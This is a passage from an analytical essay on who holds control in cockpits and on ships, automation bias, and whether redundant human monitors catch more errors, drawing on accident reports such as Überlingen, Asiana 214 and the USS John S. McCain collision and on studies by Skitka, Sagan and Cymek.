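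After 2:11:37 the crew may have been wrong about who had control, at least briefly. The left-seat pilot had announced his takeover in unusual words and received no answer, and his colleague silently reversed it for reasons the BEA could not explain. More than two minutes later, both pilots made inputs simultaneously, so two people clearly had control at once. At least one pilot was handling the aircraft at each of the moments in the table.

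Even a clean takeover might not have saved the aircraft. When the left-seat pilot had priority, he moved his stick fully left to counter a roll and did not push the nose down. Neither pilot mentioned the stall warning.

The captain was back in the cockpit for the last 2 minutes 46 seconds, but the co-pilots stayed in the two flying seats, so he had no control stick and could act only by telling them what to do. He had missed the events that led to the stall, the stall warning kept stopping and starting, and the BEA concluded that he had not identified the stall. Changing seats in an aircraft that was rolling by up to 40 degrees would have taken time and achieved little unless he identified the stall.

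Rank is a poor explanation for what went wrong between two co-pilots. The captain had implicitly put the less experienced one in charge, but the more experienced one, in the left seat, gradually took the lead without conflict or a formal transfer. Nothing suggests that he was afraid to correct his colleague. Rank may have mattered in another way, because waiting for the captain took up much of his attention, but he was overwhelmed by then and it was reasonable to call for help.

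### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a captain took over control from his first officer, interrupting a correction the first officer had already begun. Their Boeing 737-800, with 135 people on board, was approaching Amsterdam. The first officer was flying as part of his training on the airline's routes, with the captain as his instructor and a third pilot observing as "safety pilot". According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), a faulty height reading caused the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, to reduce the engines to idle. The crew did not react to the falling speed until the control columns began to shake at 460 feet, warning of a stall.

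The first officer responded at once by pushing both the column and the thrust levers forward. The captain then took over control, which the Board assumes interrupted the first officer's push on the levers. The autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers straight back to idle and then disconnected, but for several seconds neither pilot advanced them. They went fully forward nine seconds after the warning began, when the aircraft had already stalled and about 350 feet was too little height to recover. The crash killed nine people, including all three pilots.

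Only one pilot at a time seems to have controlled the column, but for part of those nine seconds nobody controlled the thrust. The autothrottle controlled it at first, and then no one did. A pilot who takes control has to take over all the controls, including the thrust levers that his colleague was holding a moment earlier. The captain may have believed that the first officer had already dealt with the thrust, and so been wrong about who controlled it, but this is a guess, because he did not survive.

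AeroSafety World (2010), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, summarises the pilots' reactions as "uncoordinated and incorrect". Each pilot could feel the other's pitch inputs through the linked control columns, but this did not help them coordinate the thrust.

Here rank made a takeover easier. The captain had legal command and was also the instructor, so he had the right to step in, and pilots expect an instructor to do so when a trainee gets into trouble. But when the captain took over, he replaced a first officer who had recently trained for this kind of recovery while qualifying on the aircraft. The captain had not practised it for many years because the rules did not require it.

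The aircraft might not have survived even if the captain had left the first officer alone. The Board writes that a correct and immediate recovery would have kept it flying. But the first officer had not switched off the autothrottle either, so he would have had to hold the thrust levers forward against it.

The formula given earlier does not cover this outcome because it includes only takeovers that happen after the person in control has failed to respond. On flight 1951, the first officer had responded, so the takeover could help only if the captain flew the recovery better. When a colleague is already making the right correction, a monitor may do more good by checking that it is complete than by taking over.

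### The destroyer USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking other vessels in the crowded Singapore Strait. The helmsman was controlling both steering and speed, and was struggling to hold his course. To make control of the ship clearer, the captain ordered him to keep the steering and pass the speed control to a second sailor at the lee helm, the next station on the same console. The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017) describe what happened next.

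| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | The lee helm takes control of the steering, unnoticed; the rudder moves to the centre and the ship starts to drift left |
| 5:20:47 | The lee helm takes control of the port propeller shaft only |
| 5:21 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering |
| 5:22:04 | The lee helm takes control of the starboard shaft, but the two throttles are not matched |
| 5:22:07 | After an order to slow down, only the port shaft slows, and the ship turns left faster |
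| 5:22:45 | The executive officer, the second in command, warns that the ship is not slowing as expected |
| 5:23:01 | Sailors at the stern take control of the steering |
| 5:23:16 | The helm on the bridge takes it back |
| 5:23:24 | The lee helmsman matches the throttles |
| 5:23:27 | The stern takes the steering again |
| 5:23:58 | The tanker Alnic MC strikes the destroyer's port side |

The collision killed ten sailors, although the steering worked throughout. For 2 minutes 22 seconds, nobody steered the ship because the crew was wrong about which station had control. Control was at the lee helm, but the lee helmsman did not know that his station could steer, and the helmsman was turning a wheel that had no effect.

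The ship's equipment made this mistake easy to make and hard to notice. Miller, Rose and colleagues, reporting for ProPublica, explain that in the system's normal mode, sailors at both stations had to press a button before steering moved from one to the other, the electronic equivalent of saying "you have control" and "I have control". The captain had chosen a backup mode because he distrusted the automated functions after months of false alarms. In this mode, another station could take the steering without the helmsman's agreement. Only a small box of green text on each screen showed which station had it.

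One-sided transfers make sense because sailors at the stern must be able to steer without waiting for a reply if an attack destroys the bridge. Sidestick priority involves a similar compromise, because a monitor who can take control from an incapacitated colleague can also take it by mistake or without the other pilot realizing it.

As the crew tried to recover the steering, two stations also took control from each other. The helm and the stern each had a red override button that brought control to the station where it was pressed, but many of the crew believed that it sent control to the stern. Miller and colleagues report that after the stern had taken the steering, a sailor on the bridge pressed the button there, apparently to help, and took control back from the stern. The system never let two stations steer at once, but by the Navy's timings the steering changed hands three times in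 26 seconds. If the helmsman had pressed his own red button when he first noticed the problem, he would have got the steering back.

When control moved to a new station, that station's settings also took effect. The sailor at the stern took control without checking his console, which was set to 33 degrees of left rudder. The Navy found that this made the left turn worse just before the collision.

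It was also unclear who was giving the orders. The captain began giving manoeuvring orders directly, although another officer was responsible for them, without making the announcement that Navy procedures required. That officer repeated the captain's order to slow to 5 knots and 15 seconds later ordered right rudder. Two people were now directing the ship, and the crew had not heard which of them was in charge, although these orders did not conflict.

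The Navy criticised the senior officers for giving the captain no support when he ordered the change of controls near heavy traffic, and for not questioning the helmsman's report. But there is little evidence that fear of rank kept the vital information from the captain. The helmsman, one of the newest sailors on board, spoke up about his steering within seconds, and the executive officer reported the ship's slow response. Before the voyage into the strait, three officers had also recommended calling up a larger and more specialised team sooner, but the captain had decided against it. Nobody is known to have kept quiet after realising that the lee helm had the steering. In the terms used earlier, the main failure was in detection (*d*), and a flatter hierarchy would have helped only if it had led someone to check the helmsman's mistaken diagnosis.

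Poor training is a better explanation. The NTSB attributed the collision mainly to the Navy's poor oversight, which had left the crew with insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Miller and colleagues report that the helmsman had steered the ship alone only six times before. The lee helmsman and the sailor supervising them both had come from a ship with a different steering system. Dividing steering and speed between two people was dangerous because the crew did it at short notice, in traffic, and did not know how to check the result. The division itself was not the mistake, since the Navy later told all captains of destroyers with this system to do the same.

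The tanker's captain had also made an assumption about who would act. *Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, Singapore, 2018) describes how he judged that the destroyer was overtaking him, so he should keep his course and speed. When it turned across his path, his bridge team presumed that it would pass safely ahead. Relying on the overtaking ship to keep clear works only if that ship is under control. The destroyer changed its lights to signal that it was not, but neither ship sounded a warning or made radio contact about the danger before the collision.

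### The ship's master and the harbour pilot

Authority is normally divided when a merchant ship enters port. A harbour pilot, who is a local expert, boards the ship to guide it through confined waters. The pilot often gives steering and engine orders directly, but the master (the ship's captain) remains in command and can overrule the pilot.

*Pilot–Master Interaction* (Smirnov, 2026) argues that this arrangement is formally clear but unclear in practice on the bridge. The pilot may assume the master agrees with him, while the master assumes the pilot has the situation under control. Other officers may assume someone has already raised their concerns. Several people can then see the same danger and think about slowing down without anyone ordering it. Smirnov wants clear responsibility for particular decisions, such as the ship's speed, the use of tugs, how far the ship may stray from its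 course and when to abandon the manoeuvre.

Smirnov has more than 18 years' experience in command, but his essay gives no accident figures or cases, so it cannot show how often this happens. He also calls the problem one of clarity and not fundamentally one of hierarchy, which seems only half right. The master has the authority to overrule the pilot but usually knows the harbour less well, so he has a sensible reason to hesitate even when that authority is clear. A junior officer who spots an error has a harder task, because he must question a local expert whose orders the master appears to have accepted.

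The cockpit exchange cannot fully solve this problem. An aircraft pilot who says "you have control" hands over the task of flying. A ship's master can likewise let a harbour pilot direct the ship, but he cannot hand over command, so he has to keep checking the pilot's orders and decide in advance what would make him intervene. Otherwise, the master may wait for the harbour pilot to slow the ship while the pilot takes the master's silence as agreement with the speed.

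## What happens when the error comes from an automated system?

When an automated aid gives no alarm, an operator may assume that all is well, much as a harbour pilot may take the master's silence for agreement. People often treat a machine's output as if the machine had rank, partly because of its record. If an autothrottle has held the right speed on hundreds of approaches, a pilot has good reason to expect the same on the next one.

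An organisation's rules can add to a machine's authority. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that training, procedures and doctrine can make deference to a system part of daily work. They find a bias towards the system in how the US Army handles its Patriot missiles, and a bias towards the human operator in how the Navy handles Aegis, an air-defence system for warships.

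People find it even harder to contradict a machine when someone senior vouches for it. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. Those who denied taking the money had to contradict both the accounts and the Post Office, which more readily believed that hundreds of sub-postmasters had stolen from it than that the software was faulty.

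In a cockpit, a first officer who doubts a machine may also have to contradict his captain. In other cases, he may be able to cite the machine against the captain. Adding a machine to the earlier arithmetic about two pilots who disagree shows how much this matters. As before, the first officer is right 80% of the time and the captain 90%. The hypothetical machine is right 94% of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs.

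| Who disagrees with the first officer | Chance that the first officer is right |
|---|---|
| The captain, with no machine involved | 31% |
| The captain and the machine, each from separate information | 3% |
| The machine, with the captain only repeating its output | 20% |
| The captain, while the machine agrees with the first officer | 87% |

A captain who reads out a display adds no evidence to it. If a first officer who disagrees with the display counts the captain as a second opinion, he will put his own chance of being right at 3% when it is really 20%, which is more than enough to justify a question. If the display instead supports the first officer's view, he should be confident enough to press the point, though the captain will give way only if he trusts the display too.

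### Automation bias in single operators

People defer to machines even when they work alone. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each operated a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched gauges that sometimes moved into a red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond.

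The eight trials lasted about eight minutes each and included 100 events in total. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce 6, and gave a wrong instruction for another 6. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the map and gauges were always accurate, so they could have checked every instruction.

The students with the aid made omission errors, missing an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, while the students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same events. The aided students also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all 6.

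Even so, the aid improved overall accuracy. Skitka's averages break down as follows.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.08 | About 6 | −3.92 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The "about 6" comes from subtraction. Students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow, so they apparently got full marks for those events. For the six silent events, even a wrong response counted.

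Whether the aid is worth having depends on how often it fails and how much harm its failures do. If the students' behavior stayed the same and failures were still evenly split between silence and wrong instructions, the aid would stop being useful when it failed on about 20% of events. That figure assumes all errors are equally bad, but in an aircraft, a single missed failure can do more harm than many late button presses. If an error made when the aid fails is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary error, the aid does more harm than good even at the experiment's 12% failure rate.

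The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it, so overestimating it does not explain their errors. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by almost as much. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, which resembles social loafing with a machine in place of a human colleague. But the students answered the questionnaire afterwards, so some may have agreed as a way of explaining their behavior to themselves.

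The aid did not make the students more accurate at their other task, following a moving target, and they found the work just as difficult. The test statistic for omissions implies that the comparison included only 64 of the 80 students, with no explanation. This probably does not matter much, because the difference in omissions is so large. A bigger limitation is that the students had only ten minutes of full practice and risked nothing by being wrong. In a version with two-person crews, the second person did not reduce the errors.

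### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, the crew of a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 disregarded a correct instruction from an automated system, and their aircraft collided with a Boeing 757 freighter near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, 69 of them on the Tupolev. This account comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

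Both aircraft carried a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which warns a crew of nearby traffic and then, if a collision threatens, commands a climb or a descent. The two units coordinate their first commands, so one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

Five people were in the Tupolev's cockpit. The captain in the left seat was flying under supervision, because the airline required two flights to Barcelona with an instructor. The instructor, the airline's chief pilot, sat on the right, monitoring and handling the radio. The airline's documents listed the captain as commander, but the Russian aviation ministry's listed the instructor. The BFU concluded that the instructor was in command. The crew's usual co-pilot sat behind them and had no official duties.

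| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend; the instructor orders a descent before the message ends |
| 21:34:56 | As the Tupolev starts down, its TCAS commands a climb and the Boeing's commands a descent |
| 21:34:59 | The co-pilot says, "It says climb"; the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down; the co-pilot asks, "Descend?" |
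| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the instructor acknowledges it |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster; the co-pilot again says that it says "climb" |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The instructor made the decision. TCAS had not yet commanded a climb when he gave his first order, but he kept to that order after it did. The co-pilot noticed the conflict within about three seconds and raised it twice. He cited TCAS to the instructor, his senior, who replied by citing the controller. The co-pilot's words, "It says climb", also left the instructor to work out what they should do. The co-pilot could not have taken the controls from his seat.

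The captain who was flying may also have had doubts. At 21:35:02 he pulled the control column back, and three seconds later he pushed it forward again. The BFU thinks he was adjusting the rate of descent, but says he may have been reacting to the climb command or to the co-pilot.

The bureau called the authority gradient steep and judged that the co-pilot had not been assertive enough. The instructor was qualified to teach CRM. The bureau also suggested other reasons for the instructor's decision. He may have trusted controllers, doubted that TCAS commands could override their instructions, or not known that the other aircraft was probably receiving the opposite command. The bureau could not tell which applied.

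The airline's manual did not make clear whether crews should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. It called air traffic control the main means of avoiding collisions and a TCAS climb command a recommendation, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against such a command. The crew had not practised with TCAS in a simulator, and the instructor had made only four flights that year in regions that required it. A more approachable instructor with the same beliefs about TCAS might have listened to the co-pilot and still descended. The BFU assumes that the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

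The controller also had equipment problems. He was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision, and he did not realise it was off. An operator who is used to such an alert may take its absence as a sign that there is no conflict, although the bureau does not say that this controller did. A neighbouring centre's alert worked, but the controller there could not reach him by telephone.

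The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, correctly in the BFU's view, but still died because the system protects both aircraft only if neither crew manoeuvres against it. In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would be too dangerous. This gives TCAS priority over the controller in this one situation, which is justified because only about 35 seconds passed between the climb command and the collision, and the controller did not know what TCAS had told either crew.

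### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 with 307 people on board hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died. The autothrottle had stopped controlling the speed, and nobody in the cockpit had noticed.

The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes how the crew lost automatic control of airspeed without noticing. The aircraft was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode, but it started a climb towards a higher altitude set earlier. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. He missed the change, as did the instructor monitoring him and a third pilot observing. The engines stayed at idle while the speed fell, as on Turkish Airlines flight 1951.

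At 500 feet the speed was briefly correct, at 137 knots. But the engines were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute rather than the 700 or so it needed. Asiana's rules called for a go-around. The crew recognised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but they did not begin a go-around until the aircraft was below 100 feet and could no longer climb away.

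The pilot flying was a captain with nearly 10,000 hours at Asiana but less than 45 on the 777. KQED's *Asiana Pilot Was 'Very Concerned' About Landing at SFO Before Crash*, which includes an Associated Press report, says he thought the autothrottle would keep the aircraft above its minimum speed. It does this in some modes but not all, and two pilots from his training class said their instructor had told them about the exception. His belief was accurate enough to work on most flights, which would make it hard to correct through experience.

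Asiana's rules also gave automation a higher status. The airline's policy emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage manual flying on passenger flights, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The NTSB thought that with more manual flying practice, the pilot would probably have noticed the falling speed and added power. It also listed the complexity of the automation, and Boeing's inadequate description of it, among the contributing factors.

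### Who could order the go-around?

The pilot flying told investigators that he found it very hard to start a go-around because the decision belonged to the instructor. He was in the left seat, normally the captain's, but said "the instructor pilot got the authority". He attributed this to Korean culture. KQED also reports that he feared failing the flight and being embarrassed, and that he didn't wear sunglasses because the instructor might have thought it impolite.

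This is unusually direct evidence of an authority gradient, because the pilot survived and could describe it. However, he was explaining his own failure after a fatal accident, and KQED suggests that language may have been a barrier in the interview. His place in the hierarchy is also disputed. KQED describes the instructor as senior to him, while Code7700, a pilot's website, argues from their hiring dates that the pilot flying had been at the airline longer.

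His deference may have delayed the crew by a few vital seconds. At 1,200 feet per minute, the aircraft would have taken about five seconds to descend from 200 feet to 100. Deference could have delayed him longer if he had already recognised at 500 feet that they should go around, but his quoted answers do not establish that. It cannot explain why he missed the change to HOLD, because he could have read the display without overruling the instructor.

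An authority gradient also can't explain the instructor's delay, since he already had the authority to take over. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the investigation, records that he said "speed" at 90 feet, when the aircraft was at 110 knots, and then added thrust. He was an experienced 777 captain, but this was his first flight supervising a trainee. The board criticised his supervision and cited workload, fatigue and reliance on automation as reasons for the crew's poor monitoring. An instructor also has to let a trainee make some mistakes, and this instructor had never practised judging when to step in on a passenger flight.

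The third pilot may have come closest to giving a useful warning. The aviation magazine Wings reports that he mentioned the rapid descent four times. A rapid descent was itself a reason to go around, so his warnings could have saved the aircraft even though he had not noticed the autothrottle.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The watch officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted incorrect positions from the ship's satellite navigation receiver for more than 30 hours. On 10 June 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston, the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB found that the receiver's antenna cable had come loose within an hour of departure. The receiver then estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading, without accounting for wind or current. Small letters on the receiver's display indicated the change, but the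 autopilot kept steering by the estimated position.

The officers plotted the ship's position regularly, but took it from the same receiver each time. They could have compared that position with the one from the ship's Loran-C set, which used radio signals sent from land. One officer looked for an expected buoy on the radar and saw an object in about the right place, but it was probably a different buoy. Because he was using the false position to interpret the radar, the radar seemed to confirm that position.

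Later that evening, lookouts reported lights that did not fit the planned route and then discoloured water ahead. The officer in charge did not change course. The lookouts' reports contradicted both a superior and the navigation system he trusted. The officer had also told the master that he had seen the next buoy when he had not, so the master was relying on a false confirmation.

### USS Vincennes

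On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, but the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis system had recorded it climbing throughout.

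An officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it. But others were reporting that the aircraft was descending, and the captain had only a few minutes to decide. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to unconsciously distort what they saw. The main displays also did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare successive altitude readings.

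Kahn and colleagues present the Navy's use of Aegis as an example of harm from a bias against automation. The Vincennes case fits that description only loosely, because nobody is known to have seen the rising altitude and decided that the system was wrong. The captain seems to have trusted the crew's false reports of a descent as he would have trusted the system, because he believed they came from it.

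### Why more distrust is not enough

"Challenge the machine more" is sensible advice for the Royal Majesty, but it would not have prevented all of these accidents.

| Case | What the machine indicated | What people did | What they could have compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | Correctly, to climb | Obeyed the controller and descended | TCAS with the Boeing's reported descent |
| Asiana 214 | Correctly, that the autothrottle was in HOLD | Assumed that it controlled the speed | The expected speed with the airspeed indicator |
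| Royal Majesty | A false position | Followed it | The satellite position with Loran-C and the lookouts' reports |
| USS Vincennes | Correctly, that the aircraft was climbing | Acted on reports of a descent | The reports with successive altitude readings |

At Überlingen, the instructor already doubted the collision-avoidance system or gave it less authority than the controller, so more distrust of the system would only have reinforced his mistake. The Vincennes crew needed to read the Aegis displays more carefully. The Asiana pilots needed to question their assumptions about what the autothrottle was doing, and the cockpit displays would have helped them do so.

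In Skitka's experiment, students who ignored the aid altogether would presumably have scored about 84 out of 100, like those without it. Students who checked the aid would have scored about 95 if they had kept its benefit on the 88 events it handled correctly and dealt with its 12 failures as well as the unaided group did. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that checking takes no time away from other tasks.

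A cross-check also has to use a separate source of information and fit the time available. Plotting the same satellite position again did not help the Royal Majesty, though its officers had more than a day to switch to another instrument. The Tupolev's crew had about 35 seconds and no quick way to establish whether the controller or TCAS was right. The Boeing's crew reported their own descent 13 seconds before the collision, which was the last useful clue, but none of the Tupolev's crew reacted.

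## Does a second monitor catch more of the machine's errors?

Having two people watch the machine is an obvious safeguard against automation bias. Engineers have long done the same with mechanical parts, and they call it redundancy. If a brake circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits will both fail one time in a hundred, and three will all fail one time in a thousand. By the same arithmetic, two monitors who each miss 10% of a machine's errors should together miss only 1%. In the notation of the earlier formula, where *d* is a monitor's chance of detecting an error, the pair's chance is

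d(pair) = 1 − (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂)

Two monitors who each miss 10% of the machine's errors will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent. But two people often rely on the same display, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did. Suppose that the display hides 5% of the errors from everyone, and that each monitor misses 10% in total, including those. If their other misses are independent, a second monitor reduces the misses from 10% to about 5.3%, and adding more monitors cannot reduce them below 5%.

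People also know that they have a backup, and they might ease off because of it. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who says that mechanical parts are "unaware of each other's existence". A brake circuit, for example, works the same way whether or not there is a second one.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), cite the psychologists Karau and Williams, who argued that people work at a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to affect a result they value. On this theory, people should loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner is good at the task, and when one person's work duplicates another's. All three conditions apply to someone who checks a reliable machine alongside a competent colleague. Skitka describes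 a 1989 experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. But she also cites experiments in which people did simple tasks better in company, so it was not obvious in advance that a partner would make monitors worse.

### How lost effort could make a larger team worse

Sagan applied this reasoning to guards at nuclear plants in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the attacks of September 2001 had led American officials to deploy more of them. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, sets out the numbers in Sagan's model. A guard working alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. With *n* guards, the effectiveness of the team is

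E(n) = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, where e = 0.75 − 0.15 × (n − 1)

Two guards who are each 60% effective are 84% effective together. Adding a third brings no improvement, a team of four is barely better than one guard, and in a team of six nobody does any work.

Bunn objects that the collapse comes from subtracting a fixed 15 points for each added guard. If each new guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, the team improves up to five members and then declines slowly. With a 5% reduction, the team soon becomes almost perfect as it grows. The table gives the team's effectiveness under each assumption.

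| Team size | No loss of effort | 5% loss per added guard | 15% loss per added guard | Sagan's 15-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 92% | 87% | 84% |
| 3 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 83% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 98% | 92% | 76% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99% | 92% | 56% |
| 6 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 0% |

Bunn finds the gentler versions more plausible, because many sites around the world use large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think the guards have stopped working. He adds that guards who feel outnumbered may run away, so a bigger force could make each guard more effective. But neither he nor Sagan had data on the size of any of these effects.

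The assumptions make little difference for two people, where a second guard helps in every column, but they matter much more for large groups. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman discusses NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects having so many reviewers made each of them less careful. He had no evidence of how carefully any of them had looked, and a hundred careful people can miss the same mistake if they all rely on the same documents.

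Additional people can also do harm directly, like the sailor on the USS John S. McCain who took the steering away from the stern. Sagan compares them to extra aircraft engines, each of which is a backup but could also catch fire. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's ideas and found that adding guards reduced security only when some of the new guards might be working for the attackers. Loafing wasted effort and made that problem worse, but loafing alone did not make extra guards harmful. These results depend on the equations he chose, so they test whether Sagan's argument is consistent more than whether it is true.

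Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives the loss of effort instead of assuming it. Each member of a team decides how carefully to watch for an error, and more careful watching costs more effort. If everyone misses the error, every member suffers the same penalty *B*. One member's expected cost is

q × mᵢ × m^(n − 1) × B + c(mᵢ)

where *q* is the chance that there is an error, *mᵢ* is his own chance of missing it, *m* is the chance for each of his colleagues, and *c* is the cost of his effort. Every new colleague makes m^(n − 1) smaller, so his own vigilance matters less and he relaxes. Cheng proves that each member's chance of missing the error always rises with the size of the team. The team as a whole still improves if a slight relaxation brings a lot of relief, because each member then relaxes only slightly.

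Adding people makes no difference in the borderline case where halving one's own chance of missing an error always takes the same extra effort, however careful one already is. Cheng's equations then give the same chance of joint failure for every team size. Someone who would miss 1% of errors alone would miss 10% when paired with a similar colleague, so the pair would still miss 1%. The engineers' calculation would give the correct rate for the pair, even though adding the second person had not reduced the share of errors missed.

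### Pairs of students with an automated aid

Skitka tested the effect of a second person in a follow-up to her experiment with the automated aid. Of the 144 students, 96 worked in pairs and 48 worked alone. The members of each pair were randomly assigned to be pilot or co-pilot. Both had to watch for events, but only the pilot operated the joystick and buttons. The co-pilot also worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio calls.

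The crews averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible 6 of each. Skitka found no significant difference between the pairs and the students working alone. Skitka and colleagues' *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the journal version, reaches the same conclusion.

If the two members of each pair had been independent monitors, as the engineers' arithmetic assumes, an overall average of 1.85 omission errors would have meant about 2.6 for students working alone and 1.1 for pairs. Given the spread in the results, Skitka would almost certainly have detected that gap of 1.5 errors. She would have missed a gap of half an error about three times in four, so a modest benefit remains possible. The study also combined crew size with three kinds of training and two kinds of display, which left about eight crews for each combination, far too few to show whether a second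 person helps only under some conditions.

Loafing may explain the lack of improvement, but Skitka did not measure how often each student looked at the gauges, so other explanations are possible. The co-pilots may have been too busy with their multiplication. Or they may have noticed errors but failed to get the pilot to act, since a co-pilot without buttons could speak up but not take over.

An authority gradient is a less likely explanation. The roles were random, and neither student had more experience or any power over the other, so the experiment mainly tests the effect of adding a second person. Rank may still have played a small part, since the labels "pilot" and "copilot" had an effect in the biography experiment.

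Training had a clearer effect than the second person did. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group learned that they must check, but also that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and how to avoid the two kinds of error. This group made 2.59 commission errors on average, compared with 3.31 for those told only that they must check and 3.84 for those told that they could. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no significant difference. None of the training reduced omission errors, perhaps because people had no instruction to check when the aid missed something.

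Mosier and colleagues published a parallel simulator study with professional pilots in 2001. According to Skitka, all the pilots worked in two-person crews, so there was no comparison group of pilots working alone. The study is therefore good evidence that professional crews still make these errors, but weak evidence about how many the second pilot prevented. Cymek and colleagues nonetheless cite it as further evidence that teams do no better than individuals.

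### Counting the checks

Cymek and colleagues measured effort directly by recording every check. Their 36 participants, nearly all of them students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. They calculated orders for chemicals, changed the fluid in a cooling system and supervised an automated controller. In each of 144 trials, the controller reported the state of a reaction chamber and what it was about to do. A full check meant clicking on two readings, and participants had five seconds to start one.

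One group did all of this alone. People in the other group believed a partner at the next workstation was supervising the same controller. They knew the researchers would evaluate only the pair's joint performance, so an error caught by one partner would count for both. A partition separated the workstations, and the partners were not allowed to talk.

People with a partner fully checked an average of 84.56 trials (59%), a quarter fewer than the 112.28 (78%) checked by people working alone. The gap widened because people working alone checked slightly more often over time and people with partners slightly less. Both groups rated their own motivation similarly, so people who loaf may not realise it or may not want to admit it.

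The researchers then counted a trial as checked if either partner had checked it. By this measure, the pairs covered 125.00 trials. If both partners had worked as hard as people did alone, and had chosen independently which trials to check, they would have covered about

144 × [1 − (1 − 0.78)²] = 137

| Who was checking | Trials checked | Trials that nobody checked |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 112 | 32 |
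| A pair, as observed | 125 | 19 |
| A pair, working independently at the reduced rate | 119 | 25 |
| A pair, working independently at full effort | 137 | 7 |

The observed pairs did slightly better than their reduced rate of checking alone would predict, so there is no sign that partners tended to skip the same trials. The pairs fell short of 137 because each partner checked less.

The averages suggest that loafing cancelled about half the benefit of a second person. A partner at full effort would have added about 25 checked trials, and the actual partners added about 13, which cut the number of unchecked trials by 40%. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit, because the difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 fewer checked trials to 31 more, so the experiment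 is consistent with no benefit and also with the full benefit that engineers would expect. The real uncertainty is greater, because the degrees of freedom in the published test imply that the analysis counted each pair twice.

The drop in individual effort is better established, but calling all of it "loafing" may be unfair. Each person was still solely responsible for the chemicals and the coolant, and every check took time away from those tasks. Someone who checked less because a partner was also checking may have done the other tasks better. Cymek and colleagues recorded performance on those tasks but did not report it. The lost checks did no harm, because the controller never made a mistake.

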